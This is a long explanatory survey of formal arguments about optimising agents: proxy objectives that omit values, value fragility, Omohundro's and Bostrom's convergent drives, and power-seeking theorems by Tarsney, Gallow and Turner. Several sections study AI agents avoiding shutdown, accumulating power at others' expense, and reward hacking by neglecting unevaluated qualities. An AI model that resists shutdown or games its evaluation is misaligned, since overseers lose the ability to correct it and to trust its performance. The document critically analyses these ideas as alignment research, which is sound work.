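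Actual Balance is a stronger condition than Minimal Balance. It requires that some unmentioned feature is now above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the present one. If it holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it started. In the happiness example, (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. The starting point (2, 2) satisfies only Minimal Balance.

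Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. If any world with feature k at its minimum is worse than today's, we only need the swap argument to show that the optimiser will take k to its minimum. I don't think this is a flaw, because the assumption replaces a question about topology with one that people can argue about case by case. Actual Balance is hard to deny for breathable air, but someone could reasonably think that enough happiness elsewhere would make up for losing the owls in one particular forest.

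Neth also calculates how much value is lost by optimising a proxy. The best feasible state has a value of 6.64, while the state that maximises happiness alone has a value of 4.25, a loss of about 2.4. Finding out about beauty and taking it into account would be worthwhile if doing so reduced value by less than that. In a more statistical setting, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether over-optimising a measure is useless or harmful depends on how often the measure and the goal diverge by a very large amount.

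Another remedy is to revise the proxy before it does much damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work if the robot wastes nothing, so that it lowers unmentioned features only to raise mentioned ones. The person picks the features with the highest sensitivity, lets the robot work on them briefly, then picks again. If happiness is at 4 and beauty is at 1, a small amount of resources adds eight times as much beauty as happiness, so beauty should be the proxy for now. Neth replies that this requires measuring every feature and how much it matters, and that people who could do that would have little need for a proxy. The method also requires a robot that lets people change its objective.

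### Proxies that leave nothing out

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) tested whether a proxy would be safe if it omitted nothing and was nearly right about everything. They used several formal definitions of "nearly right".

The model represents human values by a function f that gives each state of the world a number, and the agent's values by another function g. Optimisation starts from a probability distribution over the states and, as its power increases, concentrates the probability on states where g is high. The proxy g is η-catastrophic if the expected value of f ends up at η or below in the limit, whatever the initial distribution and method of optimisation. It is simply called catastrophic if η is the lowest value that f can approach. This definition is demanding, since a proxy that meets the condition under only some methods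 of optimisation doesn't qualify.

The simplest test applies to a world with finitely many states, where f is the value people give each state, from 0 to 1, and g is the value the agent gives it. The agent passes if f and g differ on no more than a fraction β of the states. If people regard no state as perfect (worth exactly 1), a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever β allows a single error. For example, g can match f everywhere except at the worst state, which it values at 1 and so ranks above all others.

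Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight. Turning one slows it down, and turning both causes a crash.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | Value to the catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
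| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four settings, but an optimiser that uses it still crashes the trains. With 20 switches there would be over a million settings, and one error could still be enough. The situation is a little better if people regard some states as perfect. A catastrophic proxy must then also be wrong about all of those states, so it needs one more error than there are perfect states, as long as f takes at least three different values.

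In a continuous world the test allows small differences everywhere and larger ones in a small part of the space. However strict the test is, some catastrophic proxy passes it, because one can add a very thin spike to f at its worst point. Cross and colleagues admit that such a spike is not a natural result of training. They prove that catastrophic proxies exist but do not estimate how likely they are. The railway proxy also has a different fault from the paperclip objective, because it rewards the crash itself, whereas the paperclip objective omits forests without penalising them.

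Their last result is closer to the problem of omission. It assumes that true value and the proxy both rise with every feature people care about, but may trade the features off at different rates. If the feasible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when human value is η or less somewhere on the frontier, the set of states in which no feature can go up without another going down. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served. For some proxy that rises with both, the best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

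To see how wrong the rates have to be, we can give the optimiser in Neth's example a proxy that counts beauty but gives extra weight to happiness, and work out which outcome it chooses.

| Proxy | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2x + y | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 5x + y | 4.06 | 1.74 | 5.80 |
| 19x + y | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| x | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Giving happiness double weight does little harm, but giving it 19 times the weight does as much harm as leaving beauty out altogether, even though that proxy still gives a higher score to an outcome with more beauty and the same happiness. The harm grows gradually with the weight because the limit is curved. If the limit were a straight line, x + y ≤ 5, then optimising even the proxy 1.01x + y would put everything into happiness, as the theorem about corners suggests.

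*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) also finds a gradual decline. It models an AI agent that divides its effort among several qualities, only some of which an evaluation measures. The model adapts work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. The agent partly shares its designer's values, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives it instead. Suppose two qualities are equally important, the evaluation measures only one of them and gives it the right weight, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The designer would want a 50–50 split. The unmeasured quality gets 20% of the effort at λ = 0.5 and 1% at λ = 0.9. It gets nothing only at λ = 1, when the agent has no concern of its own for that quality.

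If every feature could reach its maximum at the same time, the objective would only need to mention each one, and the weights would not matter. Cross and colleagues call feasible regions "sturdy" if they rule out even partial catastrophe in this way, but consider such regions unnatural. They also consider it unnatural for a region to allow the worst possible state to result from optimising a proxy that rises with every feature.

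### Whether one omission is enough to ruin everything

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which Cross and colleagues set out to model, makes a bolder claim than any of these theorems. Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail.

The essay describes minds that have every human value except one. A mind without boredom finds a single excellent experience and replays it forever. Another wants the feelings of making a discovery or helping a friend but does not care whether the discovery or the friend is real, so it gives itself the feelings and does nothing else. A third makes real discoveries but does not value subjective experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky is not sure that this third mind is possible. He thinks losing some values would do less damage, but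 that there is more than one value whose loss would leave the future worthless.

The swap argument can't establish this on its own. It shows that an omitted feature falls to its lower bound, but how much that matters depends on how the features combine. If happiness and beauty add up, moving from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) lowers true value from 6 to 4.25. If they multiply instead, so that true value is xy, the same move lowers it from 9 to 0. True value also ends at 0 from any other starting point, so Actual Balance holds for every starting point that has some of both.

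Yudkowsky's imagined minds are best read as evidence that some human values combine by multiplying. Many people who picture the endlessly repeated experience feel that the lack of variety ruins everything else about it, rather than just making it somewhat less good. But this evidence depends on the reader's judgement. Someone who thinks eternal bliss would be worth a great deal even without variety has no reason, mathematical or otherwise, to accept the premise that these values multiply.

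### Omitted features that survive

Yudkowsky also argues that valuable things come into being because a goal system that values them acts to create them, so a wonderful future would not appear on its own. A reply in the discussion of *On the fragility of values*, a later post on the same theme, points out that the modern world makes enormous amounts of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it. An omitted feature can therefore increase as a by-product of what the optimiser does.

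Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude by-products when they assume that resource use rises with every feature. If we drop that assumption for one unmentioned feature, lowering it may no longer free resources for the features in the objective. The pattern of stars in the night sky, for example, takes no resources from a paperclip factory, at least until the factory's owner can reach the stars. Suppose beauty also took no resources, so that the limit was 2ˣ ≤ 20. Lowering beauty would free nothing for happiness, so the optimiser would have no reason to change beauty or to protect it, and could destroy it by accident.

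The argument also needs a proxy that can always go higher, unlike the goal of having exactly a hundred paperclips. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises this against Russell's remark, with an AI that should make exactly 15 widgets, but goes on to argue that uncertainty brings the problem back. If v is the number of widgets and the objective is −(v − 15)², its expected value is

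−Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

where Var(v) measures how widely v varies around its average E[v]. An ordinary method that makes 15 widgets on average takes care of the second term. The AI can still improve the first by making breakdowns and shortages rarer, for example by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers, and that requires resources from somewhere.

An unmentioned feature is more likely to survive if a mentioned feature needs it. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), in a review of earlier models, explains that economists call two tasks complements if effort on one makes effort on the other easier, and substitutes if it makes the other harder. According to an economics text from Saylor Academy, when a worker has several tasks, a stronger incentive for one increases the effort put into its complements and reduces the effort put into its substitutes.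 Unmentioned features that are complements of paperclips can therefore do well under a paperclip maximiser.

But they do well only up to a point. Suppose the forest that traps dust covers ten hectares, and with f hectares left standing the factory makes 100 + 12f − f² million paperclips a year. With no forest it makes 100 million, because dust keeps stopping the machines. With all ten hectares it makes 120 million, because there is little room to build. The maximum is 136 million, at six hectares. The optimiser would therefore clear four hectares and look after the other six. If fire reduced the forest to three hectares, it would replant until there were six again, but it would not add a seventh for the sake of the owls.

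## Efficiency, and whether most goals call for the same means

If the paperclip maximiser that kept six hectares of forest had kept a seventh, it would have made a million fewer clips a year. Judged by its objective, the seventh hectare would be waste, though someone who cared about owls might think it the best-used land on the site.

Efficiency is how much of an objective an agent gets from each unit of resource, so the word has no meaning until the objective is specified. Suppose a hectare of plantation yields eight tonnes of timber a year and houses one pair of owls, while a hectare of old woodland yields three tonnes and houses four pairs. The plantation is nearly three times as efficient at producing timber and a quarter as efficient at producing owls. An objective that mentions neither timber nor owls doesn't rank the two. So even if every rational agent is efficient, rational agents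 need not agree on what counts as waste. A paperclip maximiser would count an afternoon's walk in the forest as waste because it makes no paperclips.

### Omohundro's efficiency drive

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them, not urges like hunger. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* notes that a person who fills in a tax form every year has a drive to do so in this sense.

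Efficiency is one of these drives, and the argument for it assumes that the system maximises expected utility. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, supports this assumption with the example of someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. That person could drive in circles for ever, using fuel without ending up anywhere better. A system able to rewrite itself would look for such loops and remove them, and Omohundro argues that a system with no such weaknesses must behave as an expected utility maximiser. Tarsney, whose own theorems assume expected utility maximisation, is sceptical of such arguments.

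Omohundro (2009) makes explicit in *AGI-08 Talk* that the loop counts as a loss only by the driver's own values. Someone who loved driving would have lost nothing by driving the loop.

The next premise is that almost anything an agent might do takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). The agent has limited amounts of these and would do better with more. Omohundro (2013) writes in *Rational agents have universal drives* that an improvement in efficiency takes resources only once, to discover and install, but brings benefits for the rest of the system's life. So the agent gains by finding less wasteful ways to do what it already does, and gains more the sooner it finds them.

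Omohundro also describes how an efficient agent would divide its resources. If a slightly larger heart would help a body more than slightly larger lungs, the heart should get some of the lungs' space, and this should continue until a little more space is worth the same to both. Omohundro calls this the resource balance principle. Suppose a factory has 100 kilowatts to share between a furnace and its presses. If the furnace gets x and the presses get y, the factory makes

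10√x + 20√y

thousand clips an hour. An even split makes about 212,000. The best split gives 20 kilowatts to the furnace and 80 to the presses, where one more kilowatt would add the same to output in either place, and makes about 224,000. A heater in the owls' nesting box adds nothing to output at any setting, so it gets no power. The swap argument about omitted values works in the same way.

Omohundro applies the principle to memories too. He expects a rational system to keep a detailed memory of a dangerous tiger, compress less useful memories, and forget an experience that can't help with any future decision. He also expects strong economic pressure to replace physical things with virtual ones, a trend he does not welcome. If a forest were useful only as a source of measurements for a climate model, an efficient agent might keep the measurements and clear the forest.

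### Acting efficiently without valuing efficiency

None of this makes efficiency a terminal value. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has 20 tonnes of steel, no other use for it, and one day before the factory closes for good. A fast process would use all the steel, scrap 8 tonnes of it and make 12 million one-gram clips. A careful process would scrap nothing, but it would use only 10 tonnes and make 10 million clips. The maximiser picks the fast process because it makes more clips.

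An agent whose objective was clips per tonne of steel would pick the careful one. If some of the steel were slightly better than the rest, the agent would make very few paperclips, using only the best batch and then stopping because any further clips would lower the average.

For the ordinary maximiser, efficiency has only instrumental value, like the forest that kept dust out of the machines.

### Where slack remains

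Slack is what an agent leaves unused or uses badly. An agent has no reason to remove it if, for example, its goal is to have exactly a hundred paperclips and it is certain it has them. Omohundro considers goals with built-in limits on the use of resources, but warns that systems would still be under pressure to get more resources if they could.

Slack also remains where there is more of a resource than the optimiser can use. If a shortage of steel limits the factory's output, and the roof already collects more sunlight than the machines need, the maximiser has no reason to capture the light that falls on the trees until it finds a way to make more steel with the surplus.

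Then there are improvements that cost more to find than they save. Omohundro adds this qualification in the AGI-08 talk, where a system removes its irrationalities if doing so is not too expensive. Suppose a search costs C clips and has a probability p of finding a method that saves s clips a year for the remaining T years. The search is worthwhile if

p × s × T > C

If C is 3 million, p is one in five and s is half a million, searching would save an expected 2 million clips for a factory with 20 years left and 4 million for one with 40, so only the second should search.

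A short task can therefore leave a great deal of slack. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligence that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Pausing to improve its own mind or hoard resources would be irrational because it would delay the milk. The paperclip objective is at the other extreme. It counts clips over the lifetime of the universe, so almost any lasting improvement would be worth searching for.

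### Bostrom's list

Some means are efficient for a wide range of objectives. LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence* describes explorers who find a huge alien structure with pipes of hard metal and superconducting cables that carry high-voltage currents. They could not tell whether it made cars or computers, but they would still conclude that somebody built it for a purpose, because many kinds of efficient manufacturing involve moving materials through stable pipes.

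In the paper that introduced the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom lists five convergent instrumental goals. An agent that continues to exist can keep working towards its goal, and an agent whose goal stays the same will not later work against it. Better thinking improves its choices, better technology gets more out of the same materials, and more resources give it more to work with.

Bostrom's premises are that the agent is instrumentally rational and that having these things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

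Gallow objects that the inference ignores what an agent would have to give up. Being a billionaire might help him achieve many things, but he won't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad makes a similar point about robbing a bank. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but so would living in a society with fairness and the rule of law, which Thorstad also values for their own sake. Claiming that agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity requires a further step.

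Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. Talk of raising the chances of success fits a goal that an agent either achieves or doesn't, such as "having a hundred paperclips". The goal "as many paperclips as possible" has no such threshold, so its natural measure is expected utility.

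### Two doors

A small example shows how goals drawn at random could favour the same means. An agent can open door A, which leads to outcome a, or door B, which lets it choose between outcomes b₁ and b₂. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw its value for each outcome independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, and two of the three are behind door B, so the agent opens door B two times in three.

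Small changes to the set-up make a large difference:

| Version of the example | Chance that the agent opens door B |
|---|---|
| As described | 67% |
| Nine outcomes behind door B instead of two | 90% |
| A coin chooses between b₁ and b₂ | 50% |
| b₁ and b₂ differ only in colour, and the agent doesn't care about colour | 50% |
| Opening door B costs 0.2 | 47% |

Having more possible outcomes helps only if the agent can choose among them and prefers some to others. If opening door B reduces the agent's utility by c, the chance of choosing it is 2/3 − c + c³/3. This falls to one half when c is about 0.17, so a modest penalty removes the bias towards B.

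### Random agents

Tarsney extends this kind of reasoning to any finite decision tree, with choices and chance events at its branches. Tarsney's random agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the labels on the outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, no range of utility functions has probability zero, and the agent is almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others. The values need not be independent. The door example doesn't need independence either, because treating the three outcomes equally is enough to give two thirds.

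Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, where a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Tarsney compares four ways to make "wide range" exact:

| A position gives more power than another if | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other does, and more | Is more likely than not to choose it |
| It extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
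| It offers a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | Is at least as likely to choose it as not |
| It extends a relabelled copy of the other's range in every direction | Is more likely than not to choose it |

This supports some of Bostrom's list, with a little idealisation. A destroyed agent faces a single lottery, which it could also have had by surviving and doing nothing. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. Extra money or energy may help an agent whatever its goal, though Tarsney grants that this case takes more idealisation than the others. An agent that values greater power will also accept some risk to get it.

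But most real choices open some options and close others, so the stricter comparisons seldom apply. The looser third one can fail to produce any bias. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Go down, first option | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Go down, second option | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down offers two options and going up only one. But the chance of outcome 3 is always the same, so an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up and an agent with the opposite preference goes down. An agent with random preferences is equally likely to do either.

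Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict what random agents tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the others with a chance of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a chance of 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one disaster prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which position more agents prefer therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is.

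The difficulty shrinks when an agent can gain absolute or nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about any outcome helps with almost any goal. The theorems predict much less in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and may deprive the agent of a quiet life.

### Gallow's three biases

Gallow draws the desires of an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, at random. Each possible world's value is drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around the same average. For any two plans, Sia is then as likely to prefer one as the other. This is compatible with the door example, where door A is one plan and door B is the start of two. Sia is more likely to choose B because two of the three plans start there, even though Sia is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair.

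The first of the biases that Gallow finds is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain result has the value of a single world, which may be very high or very low. An act that could lead to many worlds has an average of their values, and averages tend to be middling. Suppose one act has a certain result and two others each spread their chances evenly over a vast number of worlds. If the values follow a bell curve, the certain act is best about half the time and each of the others about a quarter. (It is also worst about half the time.)

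Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow illustrates the latter with a game in which Sia can either take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes, the first has only a 10% chance of being the best, so there is a 90% chance that she waits on the first day.

This bias differs from a bias towards survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe exit, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again, so playing may lead to many further choices. If her desires are drawn at random and everything else is equal, she is much more likely to play than to exit.

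Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, better thinking, new technology or resources. New technology might give Sia more choices but make the results less predictable, in which case the biases would conflict. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow admitted to having no idea which bias would be stronger in such a case.

Tarsney finds more support for Bostrom's list than Gallow does, largely because they count different things as outcomes. In Tarsney's trees, different routes can lead to the same outcome, so an agent with extra steel can still get everything it could have had without the steel. Gallow's worlds include the agent's own choices, so making a million clips after collecting extra steel is a different world from making a million clips without it, and Sia might happen to dislike collecting steel.

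Gallow's approach seems more suitable for an agent about which we know nothing, but it fits a paperclip maximiser badly because that agent's objective does not depend on how the paperclips are obtained. Gallow's independence assumption also allows two worlds that differ by one blade of grass to have very different values. Goals such as "as many paperclips as possible" or "as many digits of pi as possible" are much more orderly, and an extra tonne of steel or hour of electricity is useful for most of them. If realistic goals have this form, they favour gaining resources more consistently than Gallow's random desires do. But that is an assumption about what agents want, and it does not follow from instrumental rationality alone.

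### Avoiding dead ends

Turner and colleagues modelled power-seeking in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In Thorstad's simplified version, an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. To compare goals, Turner and colleagues reassign the rewards among the states in every possible way. They say a move is better for "most" goals if at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the alternative.

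Turner and colleagues prove that if one move opens up a relabelled copy of everything another move offers, and the agent cannot reach either region by any other move, then the first move is better for most goals in this sense. In one of their examples, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, while the right-hand room has two states in which the agent can stay indefinitely. For a very patient agent, the choice between that room and shutdown is therefore the same as in the door example, and the room is better for two thirds of the possible orderings. They conclude that optimal agents will tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that far-sighted ones will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

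Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas the worry is about disempowering people. The conjecture is supposed to connect the two, but the theorems don't prove it. An agent could avoid shutdown without disempowering anyone.

Another objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it is better for most goals than entering either room. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then designers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, and would value them alike. Thorstad has considerable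 sympathy for that reply, but points out that it gives up on counting states, which is how Turner and colleagues reached their conclusion about shutdown. This is a serious problem because whether b₁ and b₂ count as two options or one option in two colours depends on what the agent cares about, and the theorem was meant to avoid relying on that.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by reassigning rewards. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more swaps that favour crime without making crime more likely. How often agents have a given goal depends on how they acquire their goals, which the model does not represent.

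That is a good reason not to read the theorems as forecasts of what future AI systems will pursue, but it has no bearing on cases where the objective is known. A paperclip maximiser avoids shutting down if that would mean fewer paperclips, and shuts itself down if a better machine is ready to take over the factory.

### Options for the agent and for everything else

These theorems concern the agent's own power, and whether that power leaves less for others depends on the situation. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and will not give way, one person's power has to partly limit another's. Gallow adds that getting rid of people might leave an agent with fewer choices to make, because other deliberating agents tend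 to force decisions on it.

The same uncertainty applies to a forest. Suppose the forest becomes a reserve behind door A, where the agent can build nothing, while behind door B the agent clears the trees and then chooses between a paperclip factory and a steelworks. Two random agents in three open door B and destroy the forest. Now suppose the agent burns the forest for charcoal at once behind door A, while behind door B it leaves the forest until spring and then chooses whether to fell it or keep it. Two in three still open door B, so the forest usually lasts until spring, but half of those agents then fell it. In both cases the forest survives for one random agent in three, because only one of the three outcomes keeps it.

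## Whether it would seek novelty

An agent that leaves a forest standing until spring could spend the winter finding out what is in it. Whether it would depends on why it might want something new, and people often confuse three possible reasons. The agent might want information that improves its later choices, such as whether there is iron ore under the trees. It might want variety for its own sake, like a walker who takes a new path home just because it is new. Or it might feel bored, as people do when they have done the same thing for too long. An agent can have one of these reasons without the others. A prospector who hates travelling may still survey a new valley every month to look for ore, and a program can avoid repeating itself without feeling anything.

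### Information that costs nothing

Suppose the paperclip maximiser has to decide whether to fell the forest and dig for ore. If there is ore, digging adds 50 million clips. If there is none, digging wastes steel worth 30 million. Leaving the forest alone adds nothing. With a 40% chance of ore,

EU(dig) = 0.4 × 50 million − 0.6 × 30 million = 2 million

so the machine would dig. Now suppose a free survey can settle whether the ore is there. The machine would then dig only if the survey found some:

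EU(survey, then choose) = 0.4 × 50 million + 0.6 × 0 = 20 million

The survey is worth 18 million clips, and it raises the forest's chance of surviving from zero to 60%. But a survey can also endanger the forest. If the chance of ore were only 30%, digging without a survey would lose 6 million clips on average, so the machine would leave the trees alone. A survey would then create a 30% chance that the machine finds ore and destroys them.

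The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent like this never expects to lose by looking at free information before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

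The proof compares two quantities. Write EU(a | e) for the expected utility of action a once the agent has seen result e. An agent that chooses without looking gets

max over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

while an agent that looks first gets

Σ P(e) × [max over a of EU(a | e)]

An agent that acts without looking has to pick one action to cover every possible result, while an agent that looks first can pick the best action for each. The agent that looks can't expect to do worse, because it could still take the same action whatever it saw. It expects to do better only if no single action would be best after every possible result. So if a count of the owls uses no resources and could never change what the agent does, the agent has no reason to either read it or refuse it.

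In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the proof's assumptions. One is that observing something does not change it. This fails in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check. Another is that the agent expects to draw the right conclusion from what it observes and to act on that conclusion.

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes another exception, in which a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. A free plot summary would spoil the novel and make the biography the better choice, so the reader rationally declines the summary. This exception depends on valuing novelty for its own sake, so it would not apply to a paperclip maximiser, which values only paperclips.

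Another of Schwarz's cases could affect a paperclip maximiser. A predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected you to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she expected you not to. You think each equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you become convinced that she expected you to and take the black box, which was worth 50 cents on your earlier estimate, so you would rather not look. This reasoning assumes causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, and looking does not change what is in the boxes. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that Good's theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, though an optimiser as defined here has an exact probability for everything.

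### Exploration and exploitation

Getting information usually means giving something up, often because an agent can learn about an option only by trying it in place of one it already knows. Exploration means trying options of unknown worth, and exploitation means repeating the best option found so far. Mathematicians study the choice between them as the bandit problem, which is named after slot machines and proved very hard to solve. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the problem to a 1933 paper by Thompson, who wanted early results to guide the treatment of later patients.

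A simple version has an easy solution. A known option pays 0.6 a round. An untried one either pays 1 every round, with probability 0.3, or pays 0 every round. With n rounds left, an agent that sticks to the known option gets 0.6n. An agent that tries the other one once, and then keeps whichever is better, expects

0.3 × n + 0.7 × 0.6 × (n − 1) = 0.72n − 0.42

| Rounds left | Never try the new option | Try it once, then choose |
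|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.78 |
| 100 | 60.00 | 71.58 |

The trial lowers the expected value of the first round by 0.3, because the untried option is worth 0.3 on average and the known one is worth 0.6. It adds an expected 0.12 to each later round, so it is worth making only if at least four rounds remain, including the first.

The agent learns everything about the new option from one trial. If the reward is 1, the agent repeats that option until the end, and if the reward is 0, it goes back to the known option for good. In a game of a hundred rounds, the agent would explore for one round and stick with a single option for the other ninety-nine.

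If the agent is going to try the unknown option, it should also do so first. *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits* (Berry and Fristedt, 1979) proves that under common ways of weighting later rounds, an agent that has once chosen the known option should always choose it again. The agent learns nothing from the known option, and waiting does not make a discovery more useful, so an option that wasn't worth trying at the start does not become worth trying later.

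An agent may also stop exploring before it knows whether an option is good. Suppose the good version of the new option yields a reward of 1 in only 80% of rounds. With 20 rounds left, one trial is still worthwhile. But if that trial fails, the chance that the option is good drops from 30% to about 8%, and a second trial would be worthwhile only with at least 44 rounds left. The agent therefore gives up on the option, even though it is good in about one in twelve such cases.

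Much more powerful agents do the same. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones a higher probability, and chooses whatever maximises its expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI explores only where it expects exploring to be useful, and stops once it is certain enough. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) reports a proof by the computer scientist Laurent Orseau that AIXI eventually stops exploring, so it may never discover the best way to act in its actual environment.

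Designers can build an agent that keeps exploring until it acts optimally, but this is dangerous. According to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), an agent with a strong enough guarantee of eventually acting optimally has to try everything, assuming it can't get near-perfect rewards forever. Every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. A nearby forest would be at risk even if felling it looked like a bad idea to the agent.

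In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested whether agents trained only to collect reward would explore. They fine-tuned a small language model to choose among three slot machines and scored it on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is play by someone who already knows the best machine. When the machines kept the same odds for 30 episodes on average, the model scored 0.70 and beat two standard exploration methods. When the odds lasted one episode on average, leaving little to gain from learning them, it scored 0.04. Cutting the model's memory from 1,024 tokens to 32 also brought it down to the level of random play.

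This fits the idea that exploration is a means to reward. In the slot-machine task, however, a model that Rentschler and Roberts trained to ignore later episodes still explored at first, then explored less as it gained experience. They suggest that it had learned to choose each option with roughly the probability that it was the best. If so, some of the variety in its choices came from uncertainty rather than serving to gain later reward.

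### Yudkowsky's case for boredom

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would do the most damage to the future. He includes boredom because it enforces a preference for a steady supply of new insights.

People find some kinds of repetition boring but not others. They don't tire of breathing or of the laws of physics, which are low-level and support everything else they do. They also don't tire of thinking, which is so general that it leaves room for endless variety. Novelty matters at the levels in between. Playing the same level of *Super Mario Brothers* for ever would be boring, and changing the shade of a few pixels each time would not help, because the player would have nothing new to learn.

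Yudkowsky then accepts that every rational agent has to balance exploration against exploitation, but rejects the conclusion that it will therefore sometimes get bored and go exploring. A paperclip maximiser would put some resources into searching for better ways to harvest material and make clips. At every point it would use the best method found so far, over and over. As the search brought in less, the machine would spend less time thinking and more time making clips. It might not even explore by trial, since abstract reasoning could use fewer resources. People, by contrast, want novelty for its own sake, even after it has stopped being useful. Evolution may have given them this taste because exploring helped their ancestors.

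The argument depends on how quickly useful discoveries run out. In the earlier factory example, a search meant making 3 million fewer clips and had one chance in five of success. Suppose the first search could save 8 million clips a year, each later one could save half as much as the one before, and searches take almost no time. With 40 years left, the expected gains from successive searches are 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 million clips, so the machine makes five searches and stops. It would make six with 80 years left, and only 25 with 40 million years left.

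If every search could save half a million clips a year, however many searches had come before, the machine would instead keep searching until 30 years before the end of the factory's 40-million-year life. Yudkowsky assumes diminishing returns, which seems reasonable for the shape of a paperclip, but less obviously so for everything a machine might need to know to turn a galaxy into paperclips.

### Is boredom useful to every agent?

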